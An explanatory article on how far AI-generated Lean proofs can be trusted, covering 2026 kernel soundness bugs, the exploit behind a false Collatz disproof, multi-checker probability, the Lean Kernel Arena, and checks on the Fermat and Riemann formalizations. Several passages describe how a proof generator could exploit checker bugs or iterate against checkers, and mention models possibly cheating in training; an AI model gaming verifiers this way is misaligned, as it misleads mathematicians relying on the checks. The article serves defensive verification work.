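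Buzzard took different precautions with a much shorter proof in July. A mathematician named Akhil sent him a 12-page AI-written counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a formal proof, which arrived four hours later as a 1,076-line Lean file. He scanned the file for code that might delete his documents, then compiled it on his laptop. He confirmed that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib and that it claimed the right counterexample. The whole check took less than five minutes.

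Scanning a file by eye is a weak defence against well-hidden malicious code, but it was a reasonable precaution for a short file from someone he knew. It would not have worked for 1.2 million lines, so he needed the sandbox for those. A sandbox protects the computer but does not show that the kernel checked every theorem. Anyone who wants to build on the class field theory proof should also state the unit distance theorem in a reference file and run comparator on the public code with nanoda turned on.

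## When the checker itself is wrong

In late July 2026, an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda if the copy of nanoda was a week out of date. It exploited a different soundness bug in each program. Lean's developers fixed several more bugs over the next two weeks.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly applying a certain rule to any positive whole number eventually gives 1. The rule is to halve the number if it is even, and to multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted the conjecture.

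On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof with no `sorry`, which he had produced with AI assistance. A comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes the disproof as a cheeky part of the launch of his company, which uses Candle, a verified proof checker he helped write. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it to Lean's developers as issue 14576. The developers pushed a fix one hour later, according to de Moura, and released the corrected version, Lean 4.32.2, the same day.

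The reduction showed that the checker or the rules were at fault, since a proof of `False` can have no other cause. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture would still have needed study, because it could in principle be correct.

The bug was in the kernel's code for nested inductive types. An inductive type is nested if its own definition places it inside another type, as in this definition of a tree:

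```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

Each tree is a node with a list of smaller trees. To check the definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, a version of `List` that holds only trees. It then treats `Tree` and the auxiliary type as two ordinary inductive types that refer to each other.

Now suppose the author replaces `List` with `Labelled`, which has two parameters: the type of its contents and a number that serves as a label. Its constructor stores the contents but never mentions the label, which makes the label a "phantom" parameter. The auxiliary type has no place for the label, so the label disappears, and the kernel never checked that the expression in its position was a number. An author could put an expression there that broke Lean's typing rules and use it to get a proof of `False` accepted.

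The kernel therefore failed to check the types of arguments to phantom parameters. Lean's rules had always required those arguments to have the right type, so de Moura calls this an implementation bug rather than a flaw in Lean's theory. Ordinary users could not have triggered it by accident, because the part of Lean that processes source text checks these types. Exploiting the bug required a metaprogram that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

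Nanoda did check the expression that the kernel skipped, but the older version had a separate bug in how it checked projections, which extract one component of a structure, such as the first member of a pair. A projection records the name of the structure's type, and nanoda did not verify that name. Kumar's disproof took an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted and put it in the one place the kernel never inspected.

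Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the kernel fix, suggested another explanation, that AI models had recently become good enough to find such bugs. The third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the kernel's.

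In his postmortem, de Moura still recommended using a second checker, since fooling both had taken two distinct bugs, but he added that readers need current versions of both. Lean (2026) warned in the notes for version 4.32.2 that the bug also got past comparator, which runs the same kernel on the exported proof. The organisation also promised to invest in hardening, testing and more independent checkers.

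### The other bugs of 2026

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search several checkers for proofs of `False`. The model found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel, though one was found there in July. These counts are a poor way to rank the systems, because Stérin gave the model more expert hints for Rocq.

Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 to correct a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel should reject any definition containing a variable that the definition doesn't introduce. It checked ordinary definitions and theorems for such variables, but not opaque definitions, whose contents later proofs cannot use. A malicious metaprogram could exploit the bug only from inside the kernel's process, where it already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

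Version 4.33.0 followed on 10 August. Lean (2026) lists twelve kernel changes in it, including the two July fixes. Five of the twelve correct known soundness problems:

| What the kernel failed to handle correctly | Could a proof exploit it through comparator? |
|---|---|
| Variables that nothing introduces, in opaque definitions (Hulin's bug) | No |
| Arguments to phantom parameters (the Collatz bug) | Yes |
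| Universe expressions that can turn out to mean `Prop` | Yes |
| Names that clash with the kernel's own names for auxiliary types | No |
| A problem in Lean's module system, which controls what files share | No |

The third entry concerns `Prop`, the universe of propositions, which has special rules because all proofs of a proposition count as equal. The kernel failed to recognise that some universe expressions become `Prop` for certain values of their variables. Exporting a proof from Lean as data does not remove this bug or the Collatz bug, so comparator needs a second checker to catch them.

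A sixth change closes a possible soundness problem. The other six make the kernel stricter or more robust but don't fix any known soundness problem. Trail of Bits' fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from September, doesn't belong on the list because its fault was in compiled code outside the kernel.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) quote Terence Tao calling this period the "summer of Lean soundness bugs". People were searching harder, with better AI models, and probably found bugs that had been there for some time, so the cluster of discoveries doesn't mean that Lean had become less reliable. Some discoveries may not have been deliberate. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* notes that OpenAI has also reported soundness bugs, and that it is unclear whether some of them came from models cheating during training.

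Many other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have also had soundness bugs. Isabelle's creator, Lawrence Paulson, discusses the Collatz case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* and says that, for all he knows, someone will find "a new and monstrous bug" tomorrow.

### Whether a second checker multiplies safety

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will accept only one bad proof in a million (1,000 × 1,000). A third independent checker with the same error rate would reduce this to one in a billion.

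More generally, the chance that both accept a bad proof is

P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did)

If the checkers are independent, the second factor is still one in 1,000. If they share code, it can be far larger. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as derived from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation". If half the bad proofs that fool the kernel also fool lean4lean, running both lets through one bad proof in 2,000, only half as many as running the kernel alone. Two checkers that share no code can also accept the same bad proof if both programmers misunderstood the same rule.

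A generator that keeps trying proofs until one is accepted can get a bad proof past two checkers even when they have nothing in common. If each bad proof has a one-in-a-million chance of passing both checkers, and the generator tries a million different ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

A generator that can run the checkers itself can also look for a fault in the first checker and then for one in the second. At one success per 1,000 attempts, finding both takes about 2,000 attempts on average, compared with a million for a blind search. The second checker then only doubles the work, instead of multiplying it by a thousand as in the simple calculation.

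The generator still has to exploit both faults in the same proof, which may be impossible. If a proof uses one trick against the kernel and another against nanoda, each checker will normally catch the trick meant for the other. The phantom-parameter bug was unusually helpful to an attacker because the kernel ignored whatever was in the parameter's position, so the attacker could put any expression there that the other checker wrongly accepted. The Lean project acknowledged that one proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in an external checker.

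The one-in-a-million figure is more reasonable for an honest author, whose mistakes are not aimed at any checker. For a proof from a system trained to get past Lean, the risk depends on whether the system could practise on the reader's checkers. Readers can recover some independence by using a checker the system had no access to, or a version released after the proof was finished. A version of nanoda one week newer was enough to reject the Collatz disproof.

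### The Lean Kernel Arena

Giving different checkers the same difficult proofs can reveal faults in them. Lean Kernel Arena does this with invalid proofs that a checker should reject, valid proofs it should accept, and corner cases with no expected answer. A checker can also decline a test, for example because it doesn't support some feature. The arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and finally by how long they take to check Mathlib.

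Many of the invalid proofs are tiny and break a single rule. In one, a theorem uses itself as its proof. Others are regression tests, which detect whether an old bug has returned. Lean Kernel Arena's *always-decline*, the entry for a dummy checker that declines everything, describes one such test based on a past fault in the official kernel. The valid tests include large projects such as Mathlib and a test named `navier-stokes-euler`, which is apparently OpenAI's proof.

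By late November 2026, the suite had 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. Five of the checkers had these results:

| Checker | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Tests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, version 4.35.0 (C++) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nanoda (Rust) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| lean4lean (Lean) | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| rpylean (Python) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| vow-lean-kernel (Vow) | 2 | 1 | 44 |

The first column matters most when deciding whether to believe a proof. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "rpylean"* reports that rpylean checks Mathlib in 96 seconds, 21 times faster than the official kernel, but it accepts four invalid proofs, which makes it unsuitable as the only checker. An AI agent wrote all of vow-lean-kernel, which accepts two invalid proofs even though Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts".

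Lean4lean's only errors are rejections of seven valid tests, which are safer than accepting invalid ones but could still mislead someone. One of the seven is `navier-stokes-euler`. A reader who ran only lean4lean might conclude that this proof was faulty, although the official kernel, nanoda and rpylean all accept it.

A checker with a perfect score can still have bugs. In February 2026, Breitner reported on the Lean community's forum that the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean could all pass the Arena's tests, though not all at the same time. Five months later, the official kernel and nanoda both accepted the Collatz disproof. The tests cover only mistakes that people have already made or imagined, so 97 correct rejections cannot establish how often a checker would fail on proofs from a generator that keeps trying new ones.

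The official kernel and nanoda give opposite answers on five of the 30 corner cases, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* and the corresponding entry for the kernel. Lean has no complete mathematical specification, so it isn't always possible to say which checker is wrong. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* criticises the fact that the kernel's behaviour implicitly defines Lean's rules.

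With such a specification, people could prove that a checker follows the rules, which no number of tests can establish. In a 2023 forum discussion, Carneiro was more worried that the kernel might break Lean's rules than that the rules might allow a proof of `False`, because a big program can easily contain trivial errors. The Collatz bug was such an error, in the handling of inductive types, which his verification of lean4lean does not yet cover.

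He is doing that verification in Lean, so a soundness bug could in principle make Lean accept a faulty correctness proof, but only if a mistake in the proof happened to trigger the bug. Nobody has a comparable way to prove that an AI model never presents a wrong proof as correct.

### How much belongs in the kernel

Paulson criticizes Lean's kernel for doing too much. It has about 8,000 lines of code, while HOL Light's has about 500. Much of the difference comes from Lean's kernel directly handling features such as inductive types and recursive functions.

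In HOL Light and Isabelle, programs outside the kernel construct these features from simpler rules. To define a tree, the program must prove that a suitable collection of objects exists and that induction works on it, so a mistake in the program normally makes the definition fail. If Lean had handled nested types this way, the missing check would probably have inconvenienced users instead of causing a soundness bug.

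Lean's larger kernel also has advantages. It can directly carry out calculations that a system like HOL Light has to justify by many separate inferences, and Lean keeps a finished proof term that other programs can check. Paulson doubts that keeping proof terms requires such a large kernel. But a smaller kernel still needs testing, as his own admission about Isabelle shows.

Breitner has started a compromise called lean-inductive-models, which translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms that a verified kernel for a simpler theory could check. The official kernel could stay unchanged, and a mistake in how it handles inductive types would go undetected only if the translation also failed to expose it.

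### The case against relying on Lean

In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and a third computer scientist argued that formal proofs of programs could never earn mathematicians' trust. DeMillo and Lipton returned to the subject in November 2026, saying that automated proof-solving has only hidden the need for trust behind layers of software. They argue that someone who believes a Lean proof must trust the AI model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the compiler, the operating system and the people who wrote the kernel. They also object to a claim on Lean's home page that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness".

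They are right that this claim is too strong, and the events of July refute it. But they list things a reader doesn't need to trust. The kernel does not rely on the model's reasoning, and the reader can inspect the translated statement without trusting whoever wrote the proof.

The compiler and operating system are a more serious concern. DeMillo and Lipton cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that a compromised compiler can insert a fault that does not appear in a program's source code. Running checkers built with different compilers on different computers makes such a fault much less likely to matter, but does not eliminate the risk.

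DeMillo and Lipton also attribute nanoda's failure in the Collatz case to "shared architectural blind spots". De Moura's account contradicts this, since nanoda had the check that the kernel lacked but failed because of an unrelated fault. Their description fits lean4lean, which inherited the bug from the kernel's code.

They worry most about what they call a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one false theorem enters a shared library such as Mathlib. Any statement would then have a proof, and a huge body of later work could rest on the error. They expect this to become more likely as machines write more proofs, because nobody will read most of them.

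The logic is correct, but people can repair this kind of damage. A false theorem harms only the results that use it, directly or through other theorems, and a corrected checker can find it by rechecking the whole library. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* lists 33.7 minutes for the kernel to check all of Mathlib and 11.2 minutes for `navier-stokes-euler`. To trace the consequences of an error in an old journal article, experts usually have to read every later paper that depends on it.

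If a checker is found to have had a bug when it accepted a proof, its users should run the corrected version on the stored proof. If the corrected version accepts the proof, the bug made no difference. If it rejects the proof, the theorem lacks an accepted formal proof until someone finds and repairs the failure. The theorem may still be true, and the problem may lie in only one lemma.

Soundness bugs are also unusually easy to demonstrate once found. Gopinathan could give the developers a short file that the kernel should have rejected, and anyone could confirm the fault by running it. When an AI model makes a mathematical mistake, experts may first have to agree that it is a mistake. Retraining the model may reduce such mistakes, but it does not identify the old proofs that contain them.

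All of this helps only after someone notices the bug. An attacker who found one could keep the proof of `False` private and publish a false proof of something most mathematicians already believe, so that nothing about the theorem itself would look suspicious.

### A bet on the next false proof

Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether a false proof will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and its flaw takes at least 48 hours to discover. The flaw can be a misstated theorem or a bug in Lean, so Max could win without a kernel having failed.

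Max thinks models trained on formal proofs will learn to cheat, and he has learned from his work in computer security not to assume any system is free of faults.

Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks experts will find the tricks quickly. They can examine the exported proof in a fresh copy of Lean without running the attacker's code, and most tricks need unusual commands that stand out in the source. The Collatz disproof supports his view, since its reviewers, including Claude, recognized the cheating.

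If its malformed definition is written as ordinary Lean source code, Lean also reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. A program could run this test on every definition in a proof and list those that fail.

Thomas is less confident about very long proofs. He says people can audit a short file well, but AI models can produce 100 million lines, and a small exploit could be anywhere among them. Automated tests can cover a proof that long, but only for the kinds of exploit that someone has thought to look for.

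## Two proofs of more than ten million lines: Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis

Two proofs long enough to hide a small exploit appeared in 2026, both by people at Anthropic working with Claude. Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, the Riemann Hypothesis has no older proof that experts have read, so the case for believing it depends almost entirely on the checks.

### Building the Fermat proof

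Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by contradiction, and Claude's version follows the same route. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run with excerpts from Claude's reasoning, describes the argument in technical terms. Roughly, it goes like this:

1. A solution of aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, for a prime p of at least 5, would give a strange elliptic curve called the Frey curve, with an equation such as y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).
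2. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that a certain algebraic object attached to the curve cannot split into simpler ones.
3. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, which means that it corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet turns this into a modular form of one particular small kind. No such form exists, so the solution can't exist either.

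Mathlib lacked much of the theory behind the last three steps, so the agents had to write it. Their first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from those attempts.

The successful run used Prove2Me, an open platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Peng also works at Anthropic. The platform divides a project into "cards", each with one theorem statement and, eventually, its proof. An agent can prove a card's theorem by citing other cards, called its "children", even if no one has proved them yet. Dozens of agents use a graph of these dependencies to see which open statements to work on next. Each card also has a plain-language description, so agents can search for results to reuse.

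People wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic. They did occasionally set priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon.

The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth, but Fermat's Last Theorem remained conditional until an agent proved the last open card at 10 pm on 17 August. Within seconds, the platform marked Ribet's step, the modularity step and Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

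### Why "Proved" was not yet enough

Prove2Me checks each card separately. It supplies the statements of the card's children with `sorry` in place of their proofs, and Lean checks that the card follows from them. This is fast, but it leaves the connections between cards unchecked. If the proofs of cards A and B cite each other, Lean accepts each proof on its own, but neither theorem has been established. A card could also cite a child's statement in a slightly different form from the one another agent proved.

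Twenty-five minutes after the last card closed, a team member asked in the group chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. A Claude agent replied that it was only "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". It explained that the site checks cards one at a time and that nobody had yet put them together.

The recheck began the next morning, when the team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source outside the platform. According to the agent's message, it was meant to confirm that each proof matched the statement on its card and used only the three standard axioms and the children it declared. It was also meant to confirm that the dependency graph had no circles or loose ends, which rules out the case of A and B.

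The day after that, the team built everything as a single Lean project, in which each proof uses the actual theorems it depends on instead of stand-ins. The build is set to fail unless the final theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms, with no `sorry`. It also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version. The final theorem's statement uses none of the agents' definitions, so a mistake in one of them cannot change its meaning.

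The team then checked the released files with two tools written by other people. Comparator confirmed that the statement matches a reference file that imports only Mathlib, found no extra axioms, and replayed the entire proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, the independent checker in Rust, also accepted every declaration.

Nanoda ran with small patches to make it faster. Anthropic published the patches and says they leave nanoda's typing rules unchanged. The patches are still worth reading, because programs often save time by reusing stored results, and a checker that reused the wrong one could accept a bad step. Someone with enough computing time could run nanoda without the patches.

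All these results come from checks that Anthropic ran and reported itself. The code is public, so outsiders can repeat the checks.

### Mistakes in a successful run

The excerpts from Claude's reasoning include several mistakes. On the last evening, an agent re-examined a lemma it had approved as a reviewer, because another agent had objected to it. In its review, the agent had cancelled a multiplication, as in going from 2x = 2y to x = y. This works for ordinary numbers but not on a 12-hour clock, where doubling 1 gives 2 and doubling 7 gives 14, which is also 2. The geometric objects in the lemma can behave the same way, and the lemma was false as written. Less than three hours earlier, an agent had caught a similar cancellation error in its own work.

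That morning, an agent had reported approving another false lemma. When reviewing it, the agent had argued that one case worked instead of calculating it. A different agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone tried to write a proof. Two days earlier, agents had found and corrected a false statement in another part of the project, and that whole part was proved less than three hours later.

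The agents also misjudged how hard the work was. On 11 August they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that night. Another step took just over two hours after an agent had estimated weeks. An agent also underestimated a lemma, expecting it to take a few days, but the proof required Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months.

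None of these mistakes threatened the final theorem, because Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false lemma. Reviewing one another's statements saved the agents time they would otherwise have spent trying to prove false lemmas.

We can't estimate an error rate from the excerpts. Anthropic says Claude chose most of them and nobody independently verified their mathematical claims. But a company has little reason to exaggerate its own model's mistakes, so the excerpts are fairly good evidence that a generator can be accurate enough to finish this proof and still write and approve false statements.

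### What the Fermat proof costs other people

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with the formalization that Kevin Buzzard leads at Imperial College London. Claude produced the figures in this comparison, and Anthropic published them.

A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 GiB of memory. This is about 563 core-hours, so an eight-core laptop would need around 70 hours even if it had enough memory.

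Keeping the proof up to date also takes a lot of work. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%), and 5,672 of those needed individual repairs. Staying on Lean 4.30 was unattractive because it predates the fix for the July kernel bug.

Because the agents proved each card in isolation, they often proved the same result more than once. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This duplication makes the code slower to build and harder to repair, but it does not make the theorem less certain.

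The formal theorems named after Mazur, Ribet and Wiles are also weaker than the originals. The agents proved only the cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs, and some of their definitions apply to one chosen equation for a curve instead of the curve itself. The project's documentation warns readers not to cite any of these results as a formalization of the general classical theorem. Someone who needs Mazur's theorem for another problem will probably have to formalize more of it.

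Buzzard told Anthropic that the achievement shows AI-written formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon", because this one has many layers that depend on one another. That is true within the project, but it looks harder for outsiders to build on. Anthropic published the code without comments, after removing agents' notes that mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. Even the agents had trouble following the proof. Hours after they finished Mazur's part, a human reviewer's remark prompted one of them to check which of Mazur's arguments they had used, and it had to reread the statements to find out.

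Buzzard's own project is unfinished and for now assumes some deep results from the 1980s. But people review every change, and contributors write the general parts to Mathlib's standards so that others can use them.

### The Riemann announcement

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website with 14 archives of Lean code. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The work took about six weeks, from early October to 16 November.

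According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge's proof instead applies a series of transformations, and he credits Claude with determining how many it needs. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) calls the transformations "theta lifts" and reports that the number needed is about the square root of the size of the sum over primes that the proof has to bound.

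Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense". The note is therefore weak evidence for the theorem. He referred doubters to the Lean code.

"The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," he wrote a few days later, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He also apologised for saying that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and said the claim had been a joke.

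Anthropic's shares started trading the day before the announcement. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied the cynical explanation for it. His motives don't affect whether a checker accepts the proof.

### What the Riemann theorem states

For numbers s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann Hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. For the first trillion whole numbers, that estimate is about 37.6 billion and is off by only 38,262, as Freedom Bunker notes. If the hypothesis is true, the error stays small relative to the estimate, even for numbers far too large to check.

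Mathlib's formal version, slightly simplified, is short:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The second line takes any zero s of the zeta function. The third excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, as well as the point 1, where Lean has to give the function a default value. The conclusion is that the real part of s is 1/2.

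The reader also has to trust the definition of `riemannZeta`. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals the infinite sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Apart from the value at 1, which is irrelevant here, only one function has both properties, so the definition must be correct.

Loeffler and Stoll reported the formal statement in 2025, so nobody wrote it to suit this proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Alpöge proved the same proposition that is in Mathlib, and that the reviewers confirmed the match with two separate comparison tools.

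The library also contains a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences like 1, 5, 9, 13. One example is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. The proof does not cover broader families of L-functions, though Alpöge said he expected a further extension to follow "with more time".

This result is easy to confuse with an earlier one from August, when Anthropic said that an unreleased version of Claude had increased the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis. Lean FRO also lists new results on the zeta function whose Lean versions passed comparator. A result about the share of zeros is much weaker than the hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros have real part 1/2 could leave exceptions, because there are infinitely many zeros. In the same sense, 100% of whole numbers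 are non-squares, even though there are infinitely many squares.

### What people ran on the Riemann proof

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the joint statement as certifying the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and its proof. It names Lean's official kernel, con-leche and con-ron as checkers, and mentions others written in different programming languages. The checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof with no executable code, so nothing in Alpöge's files could interfere with them.

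Dozens of people built the library independently and got the same exported file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*. The matching files make it very unlikely that an altered file on one computer misled the checkers.

The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland published the most detailed record, a log of his checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes the log as it stood on 22 November. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. A separate build on a machine with no network connection reproduced the exported proof, a file of more than 61.5 billion bytes, byte for byte.

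Nanoda accepted the full export in about 28 minutes and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes, according to HeadTopics. Lean4lean also accepted all the modules, but Sutherland had to raise a computation limit for five of them. He also used the theorem to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, which is a useful test of whether the formal version states the hypothesis correctly.

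*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) lists two checks as still running on 22 November, the day after the communities announced their confidence. They were the official kernel's recheck of the full export and an end-to-end test. The kernel had already accepted every module separately, but checking a module this way takes the modules it imports as given. A run on the full export also tests that the modules fit together. Nanoda and con-leche had already checked the full export, so there is little reason to expect the official kernel's recheck to find a problem.

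Con-leche and con-ron are especially interesting after the summer's soundness bugs because, Mint reports, each has a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. ENTER.CO says the same of nanoda, but this is probably a mistake, since people found soundness bugs in it in March and July.

These guarantees require assumptions beyond Lean's own, since they imply that Lean's rules are consistent, and a faulty compiler could undermine them. But a false proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would now have to get past several checkers with different designs, and Alpöge's code appeared before anyone outside Anthropic had chosen which checkers to run.

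### What mathematicians said

Before the results came in, Buzzard wanted to see first whether the code compiled, according to RMF24's *Czy AI pomogła rozwiązać jedną z największych zagadek matematyki?*. Alex Kontorovich called the computer "way pickier than I am" in HeadTopics' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude AI Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. He thought a proof that satisfied Lean would very likely satisfy him too, but said he would still have to work to understand it.

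After the checks, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet, ENTER.CO reports. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation of the methods. He also repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by December whether to award Alpöge its million-dollar prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its president, Martin Bridson, said the prize rules dated from "a pre-AI era". The rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a delay of years would not mean the institute had found an error.

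HuffPost Greece's *Μαθηματικός έλυσε με το ΑΙ την άλυτη από αιώνες υπόθεση Riemann* reports that Alessandro Masullo had published another claimed proof of the generalized hypothesis at about the same time, without AI, and that nobody had yet checked it by computer. Lean accepted Alpöge's proof, but Masullo's argument could still be wrong, even if both men claim the same true theorem. Experts will have to read his paper or have it formalized.

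The table compares the checks on the two Anthropic proofs, with the Riemann results as of 22 November unless it gives another date.

| Check | Fermat's Last Theorem | Riemann Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | One line about whole numbers, from which the build derives Mathlib's version | Mathlib's existing definition |
| Build from source | Anthropic's team built all 29,511 theorems as one project | Sutherland and dozens of others built all 175,187 modules |
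| Axioms | The three standard ones, with no `sorry` | The three standard ones, for all five main theorems |
| Comparison with a reference statement | Comparator confirmed a match | Two separate tools confirmed a match |
| Lean's official kernel | Accepted the whole proof in comparator's replay | Accepted every module separately; Sutherland's run on the full export was unfinished |
| Independent checkers | Nanoda, with speed patches | Nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean in Sutherland's log; the joint statement also names con-ron |
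| Who ran the reported checks | Anthropic's team | Sutherland and members of the Lean and Mathlib communities |
| Proof that people can read | Wiles's proof of 1995 and later simplifications | A draft explanation by Rubinstein, but no complete account by late November |
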